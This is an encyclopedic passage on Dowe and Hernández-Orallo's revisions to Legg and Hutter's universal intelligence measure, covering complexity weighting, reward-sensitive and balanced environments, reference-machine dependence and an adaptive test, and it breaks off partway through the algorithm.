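# Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's critique and revision of Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure

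## The Legg–Hutter measure and the tests that preceded it

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how capable an agent is in general, whether it is a computer program, an animal or a person. Shane Legg, then at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, and Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University, set it out at length in 2007. An agent's score is its expected reward across every environment that a computer could run, with simple environments counting for more than complex ones. In 2010, the computer scientists David L. Dowe, of Monash University in Melbourne, and José Hernández-Orallo, of the Universitat Politècnica de València, argued that nobody could test a real agent with this measure as it stood, and they proposed changes to most of its parts.

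### Agents, environments and rewards

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed existing definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this precise, they borrowed the set-up of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. The agent sends an action to the environment, which is itself a program and returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent then chooses its next action based on everything that has happened so far. Its goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but it has to find out what earns reward in each environment.

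One of their examples is a game with two coins. The agent guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2), observes the coins, and receives a reward of 1 if it guessed right. If the coins are fair, the best policy (the rule by which the agent chooses its actions) is to guess 1 every time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

Legg and Hutter used rewards because an examiner can train a dog, or a machine they know nothing about, without being able to explain the task to it in words. The drawback, which Legg and Hutter acknowledged, is that an agent may score badly either because it could not do the task or because it never worked out what the task was.

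### Complexity and the weighting of environments

The measure covers all computable environments, meaning those whose behaviour, including any probabilities, a computer can calculate. There are infinitely many, so an average cannot give them all equal weight. Legg and Hutter therefore weighted each environment according to its Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.

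A program can produce the string 1010101010101010 by printing 10 eight times. This saves little or nothing over writing out the sixteen digits, but a program that prints 10 a million times is only slightly longer. A million digits from coin tosses will almost certainly need a program about as long as the string itself, and so have a much higher K than the patterned string. No algorithm can compute K for every string.

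The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. K is therefore defined relative to a reference machine, the universal computer or programming language used to measure program lengths. Any universal machine can simulate any other by first running a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the object is. This change is small for long objects, but for very short programs it can be as large as K itself. Legg and Hutter conceded that the ranking of two agents can change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents and simple machines, and said that no one had yet found an elegant solution.

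An environment of complexity K gets the weight 2^(−K), and this weighting is known as the universal distribution. Each additional bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has weight 1/1,024 and one that takes 11 bits has weight 1/2,048. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ whose total reward can never exceed 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ over an unlimited number of interactions. V stands for success at the goal, the sum for the "wide range of environments", and the factor 2^(−K(μ)) for how much each environment counts.

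The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. IQ tests mark 10 as correct, so in effect they test whether people apply the razor. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has the same problem at every step, since many hypotheses fit what it has seen. Legg and Hutter wanted agents that lean towards the simple hypothesis to do better on average, which happens only if simple environments carry more weight. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe later disagreed with them about, among other things, whether simple environments should carry as much weight as 2^(−K) gives them.

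Complexity here is a property of the environment, and a complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter imagined an intricately structured environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It has high K and therefore low weight, but an agent that does nothing would score perfectly in it.

The cap on total reward addresses a separate problem. Without it, two agents of very different ability might both accumulate infinite reward. Reinforcement learning usually avoids this by discounting the future, multiplying the reward at step i by γ^i for some γ below 1. But the ranking of agents then depends on γ. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the totals are 90 and 36. After 1,000 they are 900 and 936. With γ at 0.95, an agent has little reason to look more than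 about 20 steps ahead, which is too short for many tasks. Legg and Hutter did not want their definition of intelligence to have an adjustable parameter, so they required that the total reward from any environment never exceed 1. Each environment determines how that total is spread over time.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, give an example that satisfies this condition. A robot has three buttons, and in front of it are three cells, one of which holds a ball. At each step the ball's position is random. If the robot presses the button that matches the cell with the ball, it gets a reward, and otherwise it gets nothing. The reward on offer is 1/2 for the first press, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third and so on, which adds up to 1. This particular robot always presses button 1. It is right a third of the time, so its expected total is

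V = 1/3 · (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 1/3

A robot that looked at the ball and pressed the matching button would collect the full 1. If the environment took 10 bits to describe, it would add about 0.0003 to the first robot's Υ and about 0.001 to the second's. An awkward consequence of the cap in this example is that half of the total reward depends on the first press, before any agent has had a chance to learn, and less than a thousandth remains after ten presses.

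No one can calculate Υ for an actual agent, but Legg and Hutter could still compare some agents by argument. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would have a very low Υ because it could only play chess, which is a single and fairly complex environment. A simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought reward after each observation would score higher, because many simple environments have some regularity that the table can capture. A learner that remembers two steps back would score higher still, because it could succeed where the reward comes from alternating between two actions, a pattern the simpler table misses. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest Υ but is also uncomputable. It weighs every computable environment consistent with its history by 2^(−K) and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe counted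 this ability to assess agents theoretically among the most relevant contributions of Legg and Hutter's work.

### Compression problems, letter sequences and a Perl script

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had separately linked intelligence to program length about ten years earlier. They were looking for something better than the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A well-known objection to that test is that a machine might pass by looking up its replies in an enormous stored table.

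Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (revised in 1998), proposed that besides conversing, the machine must have "a concise, compressed representation of the subject domain". A table of ready-made answers fails this requirement because it is not concise. They proposed adding compression problems to the test, reasoning that compressing data requires finding regularities in them, which is what inductive inference consists of. Dowe worked in a statistical tradition called Minimum Message Length, which makes this connection exact. It takes the best theory of some data to be the one that gives the shortest message containing both the theory and the data encoded with its help. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe later described inductive ability as necessary for intelligence, though possibly not sufficient.

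Hernández-Orallo's proposal was closer to an ordinary IQ test. The C-test, which he published with Minaya-Collado in 1998, asks the test-taker to continue sequences of letters. An easy item is a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, where the answer is g, because two sequences alternate, one running backwards through the alphabet from a to z, y and x, and the other going forward two letters at a time. Such puzzles already existed, but Hernández-Orallo added a way to grade them without first trying them out on people. He calculated each item's complexity with Levin's Kt, a computable relative of K that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The two items above have complexities of 9 and 12. He also admitted only sequences with no rival explanation of similar complexity, so that each item has one defensible answer and the choice of reference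 machine matters less.

The C-test's items ran from complexity 7 to 14. Items below 7 looked trivial, and items above 14 were very hard even for the authors. People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their scores on a conventional IQ test. In *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) called the experimental procedure "amateur" and noted that many other difficult tasks also correlate with IQ. Still, the items' complexity came from a formula, and people's scores agreed with a measure that psychologists had spent a century refining.

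In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) described a Perl program of about 960 lines, written as a student project at Monash. It searched each question for keywords such as "next" and "sequence", guessed the question's type, and tried rules for arithmetic and geometric progressions, Fibonacci series and powers. For questions about missing parts of words, it searched a word list. On twelve IQ tests it averaged 96.27, close to the human norm of 100. It scored between 95 and 112.5 on nine of the tests, and 59, 60 and 84 on the other three. Sanghi and Dowe attributed the difference to the tests' content, since the program did well on arithmetic and patterns and badly on language and general knowledge.

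A person retyped most of the questions into a form the program could read, and for a picture question with n options the program received 1/n of a mark, the expected score from guessing. Its result is therefore weak evidence that a machine could take an IQ test unaided. This does not weaken Sanghi and Dowe's point, because they were not claiming that the program was intelligent. It scored near average even though nobody would call it intelligent. An IQ test relies on the assumption that someone who can continue number series can also do many other things, which is true of people but not of a program.

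The C-test had the same weakness. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, the Perl program could score slightly better than humans on it and solved some of the high-complexity items. They held that this did not affect the theory connecting such exercises to inductive inference, but that their research plan had been "hit by a fatal torpedo".

### A definition or a test

Legg and Hutter had a different complaint about the C-test. Its environments are passive, meaning that the examinee's actions can affect its rewards but never what it sees next, so it doesn't need to plan. They wrote that succeeding in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Hernández-Orallo had seen part of this problem, and in 2000 had suggested giving the exercises one at a time, with rewards and penalties after each guess. Universal intelligence went much further by using environments in which every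 action can change what follows.

Legg and Hutter made a table that paired each kind of environment with an ideal agent and a "universal test". Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reproduced it and then made their own version, with a separate column for definitions. The ideal agent for passive environments is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction that weights hypotheses by the length of their programs.

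| Environment | Ideal agent | "Universal test" (Legg and Hutter) | Definition (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe) | Test (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Solomonoff induction | C-test | Comprehension or inductive ability | C-test; Turing test with induction problems |
| Active | AIXI | Universal intelligence | Universal intelligence | ? |

The question mark is fair, but it corrects Legg and Hutter's label more than their view of the measure. They introduced their table with the words "if we gloss over some technicalities". Elsewhere in the same paper they said they were offering a definition, not a practical test, and they marked their proposal as a definition in a comparison of eleven proposals. They called constructing a workable test the central challenge for future work. They were looser in a companion survey, *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007),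 where they wrote of the "universal intelligence test", but they also said that someone would first have to find a replacement for K. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledged that Legg and Hutter had admitted this.

The two pairs differed mainly over whether the definition or the test should come first. Legg and Hutter argued by analogy with randomness. A sequence is random if it has no regularity, but nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians run a battery of tests and accept that they may miss some. If they instead defined randomness as passing the battery, anyone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passed. Legg and Hutter concluded that researchers should define intelligence as cleanly as possible and improve the tests without changing the definition. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replied that a general and formally grounded test supplies a definition, whereas a definition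 does not supply a test. In slides for a talk on *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) wrote more bluntly that to get a feasible test, "we will have to 'redefine' it".

The Perl program fits Legg and Hutter's side of this argument fairly well, since it is much like the regular sequence that passes the battery. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had the stronger case on the practical question. Legg and Hutter had briefly sketched a future test that would generate environments at random, run the agent in each, weight the scores by complexity, and use something like Levin's Kt in place of K. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe agreed that it might seem enough to add a finite sample of environments, a limit on the number of interactions and a computable substitute for K, but when they tried to build a test that way, they found that each of the three steps caused its own problems.

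## Making the measure computable and choosing environments that tell agents apart

### Finite samples and response times

Universal intelligence has three features that stop anyone from computing it. It adds up scores over infinitely many environments, it lets each one run for infinitely many interactions, and it weights them by the uncomputable K. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe dealt with the first two by drawing a finite number of environments, m, and letting the agent interact n times with each. The score becomes

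Υ(π) = (1/m) · Σ V(π, μ, n)

where the sum runs over the m sampled environments and V(π, μ, n) is the agent's total reward after n interactions. The weights have gone from the formula because they now act through the draw: the heavier an environment, the more likely it is to enter the sample. The tester has to choose m and n as well as a reference machine, though Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expected all three choices to matter less as m and n grow.

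Replacing K took more thought, because computability was only half the problem. K ignores how long a program takes to run. A very short program can take years to produce its next output, so a test of ten environments with a hundred interactions each could be finite on paper and still impossible to finish. Levin's Kt does count running time, but it was meant for programs that print a finite string. An environment never ends, so its total running time is infinite. The average time per interaction is no better, since there are many ways to average over an endless run and the result may not converge. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore used the longest wait:

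Ktmax(μ, n) = min over programs p for μ of [length(p) + log(longest response time of p within n interactions)]

The response time is the number of computation steps between the agent's action and the next reward and observation. The maximum is over every sequence of actions the agent could take. Counting steps instead of seconds keeps an environment's complexity independent of the computer's speed.

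Suppose two programs produce the same environment. One is 20 bits long and takes up to 1,024 steps to respond, while the other is 25 bits long and takes at most 16. Adding each program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its longest response time gives 20 + 10 = 30 and 25 + 4 = 29, so Ktmax is the smaller total, 29. The weight of an environment is now 2^(−Ktmax), so for a given program length, doubling the longest response time halves the weight.

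The limit n is necessary even for environments that are clearly computable. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe give the example of an environment whose i-th output depends on whether i is prime. The program is short, but the check takes longer as i grows, so response times have no upper bound over an unlimited run. Ktmax would be infinite, and a reasonable environment would get no weight. If n is set to a thousand interactions, the longest response time is finite and the environment can be included.

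With the limit in place, Ktmax excludes only environments that at some point fail to respond, and it makes slow ones rare, so it loses little generality. However, an environment's complexity now depends on a number that the tester picks. In their slides, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe left open whether a variant without this parameter would work.

### Environments in which actions matter

Many computable environments give every agent the same score. One such environment returns the same observation and reward forever, and its program is so short that it is among the most probable environments on many reference machines. Others return random rewards or take them from the digits of π. In Legg and Hutter's infinite sum, these environments add about the same amount to every agent's Υ and so leave the ranking unchanged. But in a sample of twenty environments, each one uses up testing time and takes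 the place of an environment that could distinguish between agents.

Legg's 2008 doctoral thesis had already described a class of environments without dead ends, called ergodic environments. The agent can reach any state from any other, so it can always recover from a bad decision. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe thought this requirement too strict, since many real situations offer no second chance. They added that agents tend to become greedier and less reflective where second chances are guaranteed, and that such environments seem easier to learn.

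Their own condition, reward sensitivity, is weaker. An environment is n-actions reward-sensitive if, after any sequence of actions, the agent still has two possible continuations of the same length, at most n, that lead to different total rewards. An agent may go through the wrong door and never get back, as long as its actions behind the door still affect its rewards. The earlier game with a ball and three buttons satisfies the condition with n = 1, because every press can win or miss a reward. An environment that gives a reward of 1 for the first action and nothing afterwards stays within Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward but fails this condition. If n is large, an environment may give no reward for thousands of actions and still qualify, so Hernández-Orallo and Dowe preferred a small n.

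Draughts, as usually scored, fails the condition. Some positions are lost against a competent opponent whatever the player does, so no later move affects the result. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe would fix this by making the score depend on the moves and positions before the defeat, so that losing in 45 moves is better than losing in 25. This works but changes the game somewhat, because resigning a hopeless position, which doesn't affect the score under the usual rules, would lose points.

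Reward sensitivity therefore excludes any state in which the agent's actions no longer affect its rewards, including anything that resembles death. This loss seems tolerable, because a test can still punish an irreversible mistake by making the rewards after it much lower than those before it. An ergodic test could not punish such mistakes as sharply. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe described the restriction as "simply a practical thing".

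The condition also admits environments that barely distinguish between agents. Suppose a lock with two buttons pays a reward only for one particular run of twenty presses, which the agent can begin at any time. The lock is reward-sensitive with n = 20, yet an agent pressing at random has about one chance in a million of opening it at each attempt, so nearly every agent will score the same. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggested requiring a minimum difference between the two totals, but the lock would still qualify if its reward were large enough. They would have liked environments in which different actions usually lead to quite different situations, but judged this "extremely difficult (if not impossible) to formalise".

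### From total reward to average reward

The finite formula still adds up rewards that are never negative, so an agent's total can never fall. Suppose the game with the ball and three buttons pays 1 for each correct press. An agent that presses at random scores about 33 points after 100 presses and 333 after 1,000, without having learned anything. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think one of the most distinctive signs of intelligence is that an agent does better than a random one as it gains experience, which is hard to see when even a random agent's total keeps rising.

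Dividing by the number of interactions does not solve the problem under Legg and Hutter's cap. Total reward is at most 1, so the average after n interactions is at most 1/n, which tends to 0 for every agent. In the capped version of the game, a robot that always presses the right button averages about 0.01 over 100 presses, and one that always presses button 1 averages about 0.003. Over 10,000 presses, both averages are a hundred times smaller. Most capped environments also give out their reward early, as this game does, because an environment that delays a large share generally needs a longer program and so has less weight.

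Hernández-Orallo and Dowe dropped the cap on total reward. Each reward may lie between −1 and 1, and the agent's score in an environment is its average reward per interaction. They also required the environment to be balanced, meaning that a random agent's expected reward is 0. A positive score therefore means that the agent does better than chance, however long the test lasts. Legg adopted the same zero baseline in AIQ, the practical approximation of universal intelligence that he published with Joel Veness in 2011.

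In their example, a white ball and a black ball occupy two of three cells. The agent earns 1 for pressing the button for the white ball's cell, −1 for the black ball's cell, and 0 for the empty cell. At each step the environment picks one of four arrangements with equal probability.

| Cells 1, 2 and 3 | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty, white, black | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| empty, black, white | 0 | −1 | 1 |
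| white, empty, black | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| white, black, empty | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

A robot that always presses button 1 averages 1/2, and one that always presses button 2 or always presses button 3 averages −1/4. A robot that chooses at random averages 0, the mean of the three buttons' averages, so the environment is balanced. Button 1 does well only because the white ball is in cell 1 half the time and the black ball never is. If the environment used all six possible arrangements equally often, each button would average 0 and only a robot that looked at the balls could do better. Such a robot earns 1 at every step in either version.

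A test can use negative rewards without punishing animals, which would be unethical. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggested giving an ape nothing for a reward below −1/3, one piece of fruit for a reward from −1/3 to 1/3, and two pieces for anything higher.

Balance excludes benevolent environments, where almost anything the agent does is rewarded, and hostile ones, where almost everything is penalized. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe believed that a tester can generally modify an environment to make it balanced "while preserving its essence", but they did not prove it. For existing games, they proposed running random agents many times and shifting the scores so that those agents average 0. This probably keeps most of what is interesting about a game, but it does not make games comparable. If two games are scored from 0 to 1, and random agents average 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, a perfect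 player can beat the random average by only 0.1 in the first but by 0.9 in the second. The second game therefore has far more influence on an overall average.

Even a very capable agent needs more interactions to learn the pattern in a complex environment, so using the same number of interactions, n, in every environment makes agents look less capable in complex ones than they are. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe added a correction factor to the formula. The factor rises with complexity and falls with n. They never specified its exact form, and expected that any particular choice would cause endless argument.

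When a test ends after a fixed time rather than a fixed number of interactions, an agent can exploit the average by controlling its own pace. *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time* (Hernández-Orallo, 2009) addresses this problem. An agent can act quickly at random until its average happens to be positive and then stop, which earns it a positive score even in a balanced environment. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe adopted a fix that removes an agent's latest rewards in proportion to the time it spends idle at the end. If the agent completes k actions, the last of them at time t out of a total time τ, only the first k · t/τ rewards count, rounded down. An agent that makes ten moves in the first tenth of the time and then rests keeps only its first reward, and one that stops after a single lucky move scores 0.

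### A class of environments built to qualify

A tester also needs a supply of environments that meet these conditions. In *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) write that generating programs at random and discarding the unsuitable ones would take a great deal of computation or even be incomputable. In *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo (2010) instead designed a class, Λ, from which a program can generate suitable environments directly.

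Hernández-Orallo and Dowe explain the idea with a simpler case. On a grid of nine by nine cells, two objects called Good and Evil each repeat a fixed path. At each step, an agent at distance d from Good and distance e from Evil receives

r = 1/(d + 1) − 1/(e + 1)

If the agent is in Good's cell and Evil is four cells away, the agent gets a reward of 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A reward above 0.5 is possible only in Good's cell. When Good always moves left and Evil always moves right, a simple agent can therefore move at random until it gets more than 0.5 and then keep moving left.

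Λ replaces the grid with a network of cells connected by arrows, each labelled with an action. A grid would favour humans and other animals with a built-in sense of direction and disadvantage blind people. Programmers could also give an AI agent ready-made routines for distance and movement without making it more generally intelligent. In Λ, at least two actions from each cell lead to different places, one action leaves the agent where it is, and every cell can be reached from every other. Besides Good, Evil and the agent under test, the network may contain other objects, which can react to what they observe.

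Good leaves a positive reward in the cell it occupies and Evil leaves a negative one. These rewards fade, for instance by half at each interaction, so an agent that follows Good collects more the closer it stays behind. When the agent collects the reward in a cell, that cell goes back to 0. Good and Evil run the same program, although their movements may differ, and they start in random cells. An agent is therefore equally likely to run into either by chance, which keeps the environment balanced. Good and Evil cannot share a cell, so if both try to enter the same one, a random choice decides which of them moves.

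Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe Λ as balanced, reward-sensitive and Turing-complete, meaning that its rules can express any computable behaviour. But because the reward always comes from following Good and avoiding Evil, a game like draughts could appear only in a very roundabout form, as the behaviour of objects on a network. They did not mind this, since IQ tests do not contain draughts either. Requiring every cell to be reachable also brings back part of what they disliked about ergodicity. An agent in Λ can always return to where it was, and it can make an irreversible mistake only if some object keeps a record of the mistake and behaves differently afterwards.

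In practice, the freedom of the objects is the harder problem, because calculating Ktmax requires checking that each object's program finishes at every interaction. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues built a version of Λ to test people and machines, using simpler objects that did not react.

### Measuring discriminating power

Reward sensitivity is a yes-or-no property, and the lock with its run of twenty presses has it. In *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, Hernández-Orallo (2013) developed a way to measure how well an environment separates agents. He used a program to generate a large population of policies, ran each in the environment and looked at how the scores were spread. Psychologists do something similar in item response theory, where they estimate the properties of a test question from many people's answers.

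Hernández-Orallo tried the method on elementary cellular automata. Each automaton he used is a ring of 21 cells that contain 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and he used four. The agent sits on one cell, observes what is nearby, and can move and change the content of its cell. Its reward, between 0 and 1, rises with the number of 1s around it, with close ones counting most. He ran 1,900 policies, written in a language of six instructions, for 300 steps each, along with 100 agents that acted at random. With the automaton reset before each run, the average rewards were as follows.

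| Rule | Best policy | Mean of policies | Worst policy | Mean of random agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 110 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 122 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 164 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The random agents' scores lay close together in all four automata, even under rule 184, where the policies' scores ranged from almost nothing to almost the maximum. Running random agents is enough to check for balance, but it reveals very little about how an environment separates other agents. Balance also depends on whether "random" means random actions or a randomly chosen policy. If a tester shifted rule 184's scores so that random actions earned 0, a randomly chosen policy would earn about −0.09 on average.

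Hernández-Orallo then repeated the runs without resetting the automaton, so each policy started from the state the previous one had left. The mean fell from 0.12 to 0.06 under rule 164, and the random agents did better than the average policy. Many policies had apparently left the ring with few 1s, which is hard to recover from. A state from which no policy could recover would violate reward sensitivity. Running policies one after another is a practical way to look for such a state.

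To turn an environment's spread of scores into a measure of its discriminating power, he drew what he called an environment response curve. One picks a target score, such as three quarters of the way from the mean to the best, and draws policies from the population, with simple ones more likely to be drawn. The ability that the target requires is the base-2 logarithm of the number of draws needed for an even chance of hitting it. The curve plots reward against ability and can be rescaled so that the worst, mean and best scores become −1, 0 and 1, which removes the differences in range that remain between balanced environments. Where the curve is steep, slightly more able agents earn much more reward, and where it is flat, agents of different ability earn the same.

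In the runs without resetting, the three-quarters target required an ability of 3.55 (about 12 draws) under rule 184, and the best score required 4.88 (about 29 draws). Under rule 164, they required 8.34 (about 320 draws) and 8.81 (about 450 draws). So rule 184 is better for telling weak agents apart, and rule 164 is better for fairly strong ones.

Rule 110 shows that such figures can be unreliable. Reaching its three-quarters target required an ability of 3.10 with 1,900 policies, but 8.87 with 9,500. The larger population contained a better policy, which raised the best score from 0.74 to 0.81 and the target from about 0.70 to about 0.75, higher than any score in the smaller population. Hernández-Orallo found the estimates fairly stable overall, and for the other three rules they mostly were. But the method measures everything against the best policy found so far, and in a complex environment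 nobody may know how good the best possible policy is.

By 2015 he had also applied the method to a game of predators and prey. He argued that choosing environments by their measured properties is certainly more effective than drawing them from a universal distribution, which is what Legg and Hutter's definition would suggest. The calculations for the automata took minutes on a personal computer. For richer environments and policy languages the computation may grow exponentially, although a tester would have to do it only once for each environment.

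## The weight on simple environments and the adaptive test

### How much simple environments count

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe still drew environments from a universal distribution, but they thought it favoured simple ones far too strongly. They estimated that the 16 or so environments of complexity 4 or less would carry about 95% of the weight, leaving 5% for all the others, "where more interesting things might happen". An environment of complexity 1 would make up half of all draws. If the tester ruled out repeats, the sample would be close to a list of environments in order of complexity. They also questioned whether an agent that solves every environment below 20 bits of complexity and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere.

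The two numbers in their estimate cannot both be right. The universal distribution requires that no program be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. Each environment of complexity 4 or less weighs at least 1/16, so sixteen of them would leave no weight for any other environment.

*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) gives a formula that can be used to check the 95%. If there are N(h) programs of length h, their combined weight is N(h) · 2^(−h). Suppose there is one program of each length, as when every program is a row of 1s followed by a 0. The four shortest programs then have a combined weight of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 15/16, or about 94%. This is close to the estimate, but it comes from four environments.

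Now suppose that programs consist of 4-bit characters and that one of the 16 characters marks the end. There are then 15^(h/4 − 1) programs of length h when h is a multiple of 4, and none otherwise. The only 4-bit program is the end marker by itself, which has a weight of 1/16. The table counts every program as a separate environment, although many programs produce the same one.

| Coding | Weight up to 4 bits | Weight up to 100 bits | Half the weight lies within |
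|---|---|---|---|
| One program per length | 94% | almost 100% | 1 bit |
| 4-bit characters with end marker | 6% | 80% | 44 bits |
| 12-bit characters with end marker | 0% | 0.2% | about 34,000 bits |

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, repeated the objection with a higher threshold. He wrote that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's Υ depends almost completely on its performance in those with a complexity of 100 or less. This claim, too, holds only for some codings.

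In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) measured the lengths of 200,000 usable programs they had generated in BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. Programs of fewer than five symbols did not produce very interesting environments, while many of those with 30 seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. Some of the shortest programs were missing because they had discarded any that failed to read the agent's actions or to write an output. Even so, a handful of trivial environments did not dominate the sample.

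The strength of the objection therefore depends on the coding, but no coding removes it, because the weights must add up to a finite total and so must eventually shrink. With 4-bit characters, each additional character lowers the combined weight by a sixteenth. Hernández-Orallo thought an examiner would want hard problems to count more than easy ones, or at least as much.

The statistician Chris Wallace, a founder of the Minimum Message Length tradition in which Dowe worked, had described weights that fall very slowly and still add up to 1. With weights of 1/(j(j + 1)), for example, all the weights after the hundredth together make up about 1% of the total, compared with less than 10^(−30) when each weight is half the one before. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also mentioned a variant with equal weights up to some threshold and a slow decline after it, but they did not adopt either scheme.

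### Dependence on the reference machine

The coding is part of the reference machine, and a badly chosen machine can cause worse problems than favouring short programs. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that for any environment there is a machine that gives it half of the weight and gives the others as little weight as one likes. This machine runs the favoured environment when the program is the single bit 1. If a program starts with between one and n zeros followed by a 1, the machine never halts. If it starts with n + 1 zeros, the machine runs the remaining bits as a program for an ordinary machine.

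With n = 10, all the other environments have a combined weight of less than a thousandth. If the favoured environment is the capped game with one ball and three buttons, a robot that always presses button 1 has a Υ of about 0.17 and one that looks at the ball has a Υ of about 0.5, however well either does in the other environments.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, applied this to AIXI, the agent that is supposed to have the highest Υ. They constructed an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. On a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores almost 0 and an agent that starts differently scores almost 1. They also proved that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a machine on which its score is as close to the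 maximum as one likes. They called the measure, which Hutter had co-invented, "entirely subjective".

The obvious defence is that nobody would choose such machines. Leike and Hutter agreed that theirs were unnatural but knew of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One could require short translation programs to and from a standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Legg and Veness accepted that problematic machines exist and expected a simple, fairly natural one to behave sensibly. Their evidence came from BF and some minor modifications of it, the only machines they had tried. They also thought AIXI would do well on any machine if it could first practise on sample environments, which Leike and Hutter's proofs do not allow.

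Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's changes give some protection against a badly chosen reference machine. The revised test would exclude Leike and Hutter's environment, which is not reward-sensitive because nothing after the first action matters. Hibbard's favoured environment could count only once in a test that never repeats an environment. But the machine still determines which environments come first, and a bad one could start with a thousand variants of the same game.

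Hibbard proposed leaving out small environments. He replaced programs with finite state machines, which have a fixed number of internal states, and admitted only those with between L and H states. This leaves a finite number of environments, so larger ones can count at least as much as smaller ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe objected that it is unclear how to choose the lower limit L, that a test of weak agents needs simple environments, and that testing takes longer in large environments.

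Equal weights can also fail to distinguish between agents. Hibbard considered environments that never return to an earlier state, and gave the same weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same score, because the past provides no information about the future. So a useful measure needs some preference for regular environments, as Legg and Hutter had argued, though not necessarily one as steep as 2^(−K).

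### Complex environments that are easy

In the 2009 version of his paper, Hibbard made another point, which he noted the reviewers had discouraged. Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, but the programs in Υ are questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so arguably they should get more weight.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe did not think a longer program necessarily makes a harder question. Their main example is an environment with two actions in which one sequence of n actions leads to something complex and every other sequence leads somewhere very simple. The environment has high K because its program must describe the complex part. But an agent acting at random finds that part with a probability of only 1/2^n, or about one in a thousand when n is 10, and otherwise the environment looks simple. In another example, the environment always returns the same observation and reward,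 except at interactions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when a complicated formula applies, which happens only ten times in the first thousand interactions.

They concluded that a difficult environment must have high K, but that most environments with high K are in practice collections of simpler ones. An agent will therefore meet plenty of simple patterns in complex environments, so a test can include these patterns without giving simple environments extra weight.

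They took low K to guarantee that an environment is easy. This is less secure, as their own remarks about Go show. The rules of Go are short and quick to learn, but the game is hard to play well. Low K may guarantee that the rules are easy to learn, but not that there is an easy way to win.

### The anytime algorithm

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe let the agent's results determine which environments come next, instead of settling on a set of weights. Psychologists already used adaptive tests, but they took the difficulty of each question from earlier examinees' answers and usually started in the middle of the range. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe calculated complexity from a formula and started with the simplest environments, since the examinee might be anything from a very dull program to a brilliant person. Their algorithm works as follows.

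1. Set the complexity level ξ to 1 and the time per environment τ to 1 microsecond.
2. Choose a balanced, reward-sensitive environment that the agent has not yet met, with a Ktmax between ξ − 1 and ξ. If none is left, add 1 to ξ and look again.
3. Let the agent interact with the environment for time τ, and record its average reward r.
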